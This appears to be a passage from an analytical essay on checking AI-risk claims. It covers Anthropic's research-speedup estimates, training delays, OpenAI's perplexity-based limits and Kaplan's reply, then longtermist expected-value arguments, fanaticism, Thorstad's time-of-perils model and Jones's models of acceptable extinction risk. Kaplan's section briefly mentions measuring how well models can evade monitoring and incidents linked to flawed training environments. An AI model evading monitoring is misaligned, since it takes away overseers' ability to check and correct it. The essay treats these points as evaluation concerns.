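Anthropic's published wording had been more cautious than METR's, although an outsider might suspect that the company welcomed a finding of rapid progress because it sold shares to the public two weeks later. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR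 used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97. Outsiders without access to those figures could not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

### How much time a short delay buys

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The purpose was to improve security and alignment, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The next day the AI Futures Project published *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), which called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but said it did not go far enough. The project argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which would probably require an international agreement because the American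 lead over China is much shorter than that.

How far a six-week delay postpones dangerous AI depends on how much research has to wait for the new model. If all of it has to wait, dangerous AI arrives the full 42 days later. If researchers can do 90% as much with the models they already have, it arrives about four days later, and the postponement may be shorter still if a rival would reach the same capabilities at about the same time anyway.

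In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to test a related promise from Anthropic, which had said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. In the simulation, this delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. Each delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the wait applies to every new model. The delays are still small because researchers meanwhile use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that these measures would not gain that much time.

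The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, reached a similar verdict using simple arithmetic. He compared the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, so a reader can see without a simulation that the promise adds months at most.

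In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the six-week training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and his critics could both be right, because a delay can erase much of a company's lead and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. A commenter, Roger Dearnaley, added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities work to safety work, which might slow it down more than the delay.

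To check a simulation like Gould and Bostock's, a critic would need to know how much Anthropic's research depends on each new AI model, which only the company can measure well. The AI Futures Project, which built the simulation's underlying model, also has to estimate this from outside. It isn't neutral, because Lifland wants AI companies to pause research as soon as possible, and a small estimate for a voluntary wait supports that case.

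### A speed limit based on perplexity

Companies can also choose to publish the data critics need. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures for how well its models predict text, going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on this and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

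A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Its perplexity is e to the power of the loss. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and a perplexity of 4. Lower values of both mean better predictions. Pachocki expected major new capabilities when the logarithm of perplexity falls to about 0.68–0.7, though he didn't know what they would be.

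One problem is that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Suppose two models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of 1/16. If the first treats it as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Companies could avoid this by measuring loss per character on the same text.

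Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons why it isn't enough for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

- Loss misses what a model learns in its second stage of training, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.
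- Companies could cheaply train a model in a way that makes its loss look worse without making it less capable.
- Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce misaligned AI. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to recent incidents.

Kaplan would also track how capable models are after training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

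The first objection relied on OpenAI's losses, which hardly anyone outside the company could have used until Pachocki published them. The second needs no data. The third depends on incidents and training records that Anthropic holds, so readers have to take much of it on trust. Anthropic, Kaplan's company, would also be bound by the limit, which is a reason to want independent evidence.

Anyone can measure the perplexity of a model whose weights are free to download. Ivanov, an outsider, had already published evidence from such models a few days before Kaplan's reply, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Ivanov found that their capability at a given perplexity rises about half as fast as capability at the frontier (between 35% and 75% as fast). If that also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov wasn't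 sure that it does, particularly if a cap made companies concentrate on other kinds of training.

Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures had a drawback, since they showed competitors where OpenAI stood. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Kokotajlo thanking Pachocki for sharing "More than Anthropic did!" Within two weeks, the disclosure had led to a correction about tokens, a test on open models and data from a rival.

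### What helps outsiders

Evaluators with access can catch weak arguments that other readers can't check. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it drew too much from a staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

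But the company decides what evaluators see and publish. When METR (2026) assessed the model Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. Amodei has proposed laws that would place evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". Such access would help most if the evaluators could also show their evidence to someone the company doesn't choose, such as Byrne's committee.

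Outsiders can use public data for a partial check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past results on four measures of capability, then tested how well each curve predicted results that weren't used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by models trained to reason. This supports the claim that progress has sped up, but it can't show how much of the speedup comes from AI doing research. Mowshowitz also notes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that there was one sudden jump and no change in the underlying rate.

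AI tools can help critics who don't know how to program, but no tool can recover a number that a company has removed. A critic can ask an AI system to explain a model's code, compare it with the written description and rerun it with different inputs. That might have quickly exposed the mismatch titotal found between the *AI 2027* code and the published curve. The critic should still rerun the important results, because AI systems make mistakes, and modellers may soon receive more objections than they can read.

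For theorems, the strongest aid is a proof checker such as Lean. Someone writes the definitions, assumptions and proof in an exact language, and the program tests whether every step follows by fixed rules. Readers then only have to read what the proof shows and from which assumptions, without following each step or trusting the person or AI that wrote it. A checker would have rejected the faulty proof by Robert Lucas that Paul Romer criticised. It would also have listed complete preferences among the assumptions of the complete class theorem, but a reader would still have had to notice that the coherence argument was meant to prove that preferences are complete.

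A proof checker can't test a bridging premise, which links a theorem to real AI systems, because it ignores what the theorem's words refer to. If someone renamed the shutdown state "teapot" in Alexander Turner's theorem about power, the program would still confirm that most arrangements of rewards favour avoiding the teapot. The proof doesn't show whether a trained AI's goals resemble a random arrangement of rewards, because that depends on training.

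The same is true of Cotra's second step. A checker could confirm that if progress varies with the square root of labour, tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. To find out whether labour and experiments matter equally at Anthropic, someone would have to measure how the pace changes when researchers there get more of one but not the other.

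## Do expected-value calculations with very large stakes leave room for objection?

In Carlsmith's model of AI risk, a sceptic can bring the overall risk estimate close to zero by disputing a single premise. Disputing a probability has much less effect when an author multiplies it by the number of people who might ever live. If that number is large enough, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction seems to outweigh almost any other good the same money could do.

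Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated the number from astronomy. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at once. Computers that ran human minds would allow many more. Bostrom supposed that a civilization could get 10⁴² operations per second out of each star, and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷, which gives:

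10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

On these figures, each century of delay in settling the supercluster wastes about 10³⁸ possible lives, or 10²⁹ every second. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their top priority, even though the figures seem to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of all possible future lives, while extinction would lose all of them. If the future would last a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth as much as 10 million years of that future.

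Bostrom made the same point in a 2013 paper without assuming space travel. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people per century, 10¹⁶ people are still to come. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ lives, or a hundred million.

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, used this reasoning to compare charities. Malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. For AI, they assumed at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and judged that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. So $1 billion buys a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing such a catastrophe, and $100 buys a one-in-a-trillion chance. They believe any reasonable estimate of the number of future people is at least 10²⁴, but they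 also tried two much lower figures.

| Lives saved per $100 | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

### How large stakes weaken objections

Suppose a critic thinks that spending on AI safety would achieve a million times less than Greaves and MacAskill assumed. With 10²⁴ future people, $100 would still save a million lives, 40 million times as many as the same money spent on malaria nets. A defender can also assume more future people. Greaves and MacAskill list scenarios with up to 10⁴⁵ future lives, and observe that the largest scenario someone gives any chance tends to determine the average. For example, a 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the average. So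 even if a critic shows that settling the galaxy is extremely unlikely, the conclusion barely changes.

When the stakes are very large, correcting even an enormous error can leave a calculation's conclusion unchanged. Bostrom's largest estimate in 2013 was 10⁵⁴ years of simulated life, or about 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave this a 1% chance of being right, and wrote that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would then be worth a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰. But his own figures give 10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰, ten billion times more. An error of that size would ruin an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but correcting it here doesn't change the advice to reduce the risk.

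Vaden Masrani complained in *against longtermism* in 2020 that "by fiddling with the numbers" people could use this reasoning to take money away from any charity. Rejecting the premise that possible people matter may not make the stakes much smaller. Bostrom considered the view that only people who will exist whatever we do count. On that view, extinction would mean six billion people each losing about 40 years of life, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But he added that someone alive today might have a 1% chance of surviving until humanity settles space and of living for billions of subjective years. If more years and resources keep making life better, the stakes are astronomical even on this view.

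Greaves and MacAskill included the columns with fewer people so that their case wouldn't rest only on tiny chances of highly speculative futures. In the column with 10¹⁴ people, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives as malaria nets, and a critic can realistically dispute a factor of 4,000. They also give inputs that would reverse the result. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes 0.001% of that chance, then $100 saves only 0.001 lives. They consider that combination unreasonable, but accept that the question is contentious.

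Asteroid detection has the best evidence of the three causes, because astronomers can count asteroids. But in the same column, which assumes 10¹⁴ future people, it does far worse than malaria nets, and pandemic preparation does slightly worse. Only AI safety still does better than nets, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists about its cost-effectiveness. This is a weakness in the argument, because without a vast future it depends on their judgment of what $1 billion spent on AI safety would achieve.

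### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

Yudkowsky described an extreme case of such reasoning in 2007 and named it "Pascal's mugging". Bostrom later wrote it up as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who defended belief in God by weighing infinite rewards, to hand over his wallet in return for a much larger reward tomorrow. Suppose the wallet holds $100, and Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep the promise. If the mugger promises happiness worth a quadrillion dollars, the expected value is $10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹² = $1,000, so Pascal should hand over the wallet. If Pascal becomes more sceptical, the mugger can offset this by promising a larger reward.

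Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less believable. If he judges the promise a hundred times less likely with every extra zero, its expected value falls tenfold, and the mugger can't win by promising more. This works because only the mugger's word supports the promise. It is a weaker answer to Bostrom, since the number of stars doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a tiny enough chance of a large enough good can outweigh any modest good that is certain. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people on average, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly let a thousand people die without saving anyone. They regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

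Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas used a sequence of gambles to show that it is hard to avoid fanaticism, which means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous prize to a certain, smaller good. The sequence starts with a thousand lives saved for certain. Each gamble after that is 1% less likely to succeed than the last, but its prize is ten times as large. Each change looks like an improvement. After 2,000 changes, the chance of success is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. If every gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" is transitive, the last gamble is better than saving a thousand lives for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either give up transitivity or say that at some point in the sequence no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly smaller chance of winning it.

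The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argued in 2022 that people should accept fanaticism, because rejecting it is worse. People who reject it must either treat tiny differences in probability as decisive or judge gambles with the same structure differently. They must also sometimes turn down an option they know they would prefer after learning more, whatever they learned.

Each way out has a price:

- **Bounded utility:** Suppose the total value of all lives can never exceed that of 10 trillion lives. The gamble on a quintillion lives is then worth at most 10¹³ × 10⁻¹² = 10 lives, so saving the thousand is better. But if trillions of happy people already live in some distant galaxy, the total is close to its limit, and saving a thousand people here adds almost nothing.
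- **Ignoring tiny chances:** Suppose $10 billion would reduce the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and a million donors could each give $10,000. Each donor's share of the effect is one in a hundred billion. (Greaves and MacAskill, whose example this is, put it at one in ten billion, a slip that again changes nothing.) If everyone ignores chances that small, nobody gives, although together they could have had a much larger effect.
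- **Accepting fanaticism:** People must then let the thousand die, and have no general reason to refuse the mugger. The least likely scenarios, about which anyone knows least, can decide what everybody should do.

Greaves and MacAskill tentatively conclude that fanaticism doesn't defeat their argument, but say that research on alternatives is at an early stage. A critic can therefore still object, but mainly by disputing the theory of choice. Someone who knows a lot about how companies build AI and thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely can't do much with that knowledge against a calculation whose conclusion holds at almost any probability.

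### Advocates who do without tiny probabilities

Many people who worry about AI think the risk is large, so they reject this form of argument. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he disowned all reasoning about existential risk that multiplies tiny probabilities by huge stakes. He thought that if something has only a tiny chance of deciding the world's fate, people should be able to find work with a better chance. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda argued that anyone who gives AI at least a 1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe in their lifetime has enough reason to act without any theory about the far future.

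Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that a society doesn't need to be fanatical to spend $1 billion on preventing an AI catastrophe. People wear helmets for a 35-mile bicycle ride, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and the two estimate that the money would have ten times that chance of averting a catastrophe. The argument is weaker for individuals, because someone who puts the risk from AI at 20% may still have only a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of preventing the catastrophe with a donation.

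Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that the appeal to future generations implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if people alive today must make extreme sacrifices, which democratic governments cannot adopt as policy. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. If they are right, a critic can refute Bostrom's argument without weakening the case for most of the policies.

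### What happens if the risk never falls

Critics of the argument from vast stakes have also used a formal model. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to show that a high risk of extinction can make preventing extinction less valuable. Thorstad developed the result in *High risk, low reward*, a paper for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*.

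Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value of v, and the risk of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20%, this comes to only four centuries' worth of value, and if it is 0.1%, almost a thousand. Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century and the expected future after it, together worth v/r. The gain is:

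f × r × v/r = f × v

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation because a higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also a shorter future to save. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v, the value of one century.

The gain is much larger if the risk falls to a low level, q, after this century. Survival is then worth v/q, so the gain is f × r × v/q. With f = 0.1, r = 0.2 and q = 0.0001, that is 200v, compared with 0.1v if the risk stays at 20%. The large gain therefore depends on the premise that humanity is living through a short "time of perils", after which it will be very safe. The table gives the gain from cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

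| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad also made a mistake. One sentence in the draft gives a gain of 160v for a later risk of 0.1%, but the formula and the paper's table give 16v. The values in this model are small enough that a tenfold error matters, and any reader can catch it in a minute.

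The model greatly reduces the advantage that Greaves and MacAskill's numbers give safety work over malaria nets. Their lowest estimate of the future population, 10¹⁴ people, assumes that humanity lasts about 10,000 centuries with 10 billion people in each, which requires an extinction risk of about 0.01% per century. If the risk is a constant 20%, surviving this century secures an average of five centuries. Spending $1 billion to raise the chance of survival by 1 in 100,000 then saves an expected 10⁻⁵ × 5 × 10¹⁰ = 500,000 lives, or 0.05 lives per $100. That is twice as many as malaria nets save, rather than 4,000 times as many. But someone who puts the total risk at 20% probably expects safety work to reduce it by more than 1 in 100,000. If AI accounts for half the risk and $1 billion removes 1% of that half, $100 saves 5 lives, 200 times as many as malaria nets. So a large, reducible risk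 can justify a lot of spending even if humanity's future is short.

Thorstad tried other assumptions that might support the astronomical figures. If value grows in proportion to time, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth gains 0.5v. The gain is 4.5v if value grows with the square of time, and 60.5v if it grows with the cube. If value grows by 25% or more per century forever, the gain is infinite, but Thorstad considers endless exponential growth implausible. Even 2.1% annual growth would raise income per person above $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century, rather than only this one, gains about 0.56v.

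The remaining hypothesis is the time of perils. Carl Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wise enough to handle its own technology, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk a thousandfold. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks this century at 1 in 10,000, out of a total of one in six, and a hostile superintelligence could presumably reach Mars. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls it one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but objects that the danger in the model comes from consumption, whereas the main risks come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way.

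Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that many people who consider the present risk high already believe in a time of perils. Ord is one of them, and such people can see from Thorstad's result which premise to defend. They don't need to be sure of it. Someone who gives a 1% chance to the case worth 200v, and a 99% chance to constant risk, expects a gain of 2.1v, about 20 times the gain from constant risk alone. The hypothesis adds less than 0.1v only if its probability is below 1 in 2,000. One reader thought a probability as low as 1 in 100,000 would be badly miscalibrated. A small chance of a very large future again dominates the calculation, though 1% is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

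Some people expect advanced AI itself to end the time of perils, for instance by putting one well-designed system in charge of preventing every other catastrophe. Thorstad sets this argument aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for a single paper, but that footnote may matter most for the debate about AI. If the argument is correct, the first safe superintelligence would bring the sharp fall in risk that the astronomical figures depend on.

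According to the forum post *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad argues more broadly in another paper that leading models omit morally relevant parameters, so people end up debating the wrong things. One such parameter is risk per century. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last for ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk must average no more than about 1 in 540,000 per century. A reader who sees only the 10¹⁶ is unlikely to notice the assumption of such low risk.

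A vast future might also favour projects other than reducing extinction risk. A commenter on Thorstad's forum post, *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, mentions models by the economist Maya Eden in which starting population growth now can be very important, making work on extinction risk relatively less valuable.

### How much risk is worth taking

Bostrom's argument assumes that more life and more resources keep adding value. Economists usually assume that each extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used this assumption to ask how large a risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth.

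A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what that person consumes in a year. Suppose that running advanced AI for another year makes everyone 10% richer but has a 1% chance of killing them all. The benefit is 10% of a year's consumption and the cost is 1% × 6, or 6%, so people should run it. If the chance is 2%, the cost is 12%, so they should stop at once. Jones admits that the 1% and 2% risks are "completely made up".

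At a 1% risk, people should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value (the curvature of utility). Let c be consumption as a multiple of today's level.

- With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. A year of life is worth 6 + ln(c), which reaches 10 when c is about 55. That takes 40 years, with a total risk of extinction of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.
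- With a curvature of 2, yearly utility is 7 − 1/c, which can never exceed 7. A year of life is worth 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c is 1.57. That takes four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

Two people can agree completely about AI and still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, because they disagree about how much being rich is worth.

Jones's second model treats extinction as a single gamble taken when people adopt AI, instead of using the invented yearly risks. Jones uses it to calculate the highest risk they should accept. The model assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year.

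| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little when utility has an upper limit. With a curvature of 2, it raises yearly utility from 6 to 7, so people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything to get it. But ordinary growth would also move utility towards 7 over time. Jones discounts later years, which makes this gradual rise worth half as much as an immediate jump and lowers the acceptable risk to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. Someone who accepts that utility is bounded can therefore turn down an infinite prize without ignoring any probabilities.

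Longer lives change the answer much more, because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and with a curvature of 2 or 3 it makes a risk of more than one in four acceptable. This resembles Bostrom's point that people who care only for those who exist anyway have to weigh the danger of extinction against that of dying of old age before the technology arrives.

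Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones reduced the discount rate, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a curvature of 2 fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halved the death rate, it rose from 30.4% to 91.2%. The 91.2% figure is so high partly because Jones chose a discount rate that almost vanishes once people live longer, which makes the future with AI nearly infinite in value. But even in a simpler example, where the same number of people are born every year and live twice as long, someone who adds up all well-being without discounting would accept up to a 50% risk. Concern for future generations therefore doesn't always favour caution, although Bostrom's calculation suggests it does.

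Jones notes that the models leave out safety research, which might reduce the risk, so waiting could be better than either adopting AI or rejecting it. He also notes that they treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and many would disagree. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds economic growth that doesn't come from AI and the option of pausing to work on safety. Houlden found that growth without AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

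### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the value of about $10 million per life that American government agencies apply when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual U.S. GDP per person, which is about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk.

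How much to spend also depends on how far the money reduces the risk. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Without counting future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Counting one future generation the size of today's population raises this to 29.5%.

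Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs. In 33.1% of runs it was zero, usually because the risk was very low or the spending achieved little.

Critics have much more room to object to Jones's model than to Bostrom's calculation. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, and the other inputs keep their main values, the best level of spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. Making the spending five times less effective has the same result. Any estimate of AI risk is doubtful, but a better one would at least change the answer in this model. The effect of spending is even less certain. Jones let the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate range from 0 to 99%, so a critic who knows what safety research can achieve could overturn the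 recommendation without disputing any of the economics.
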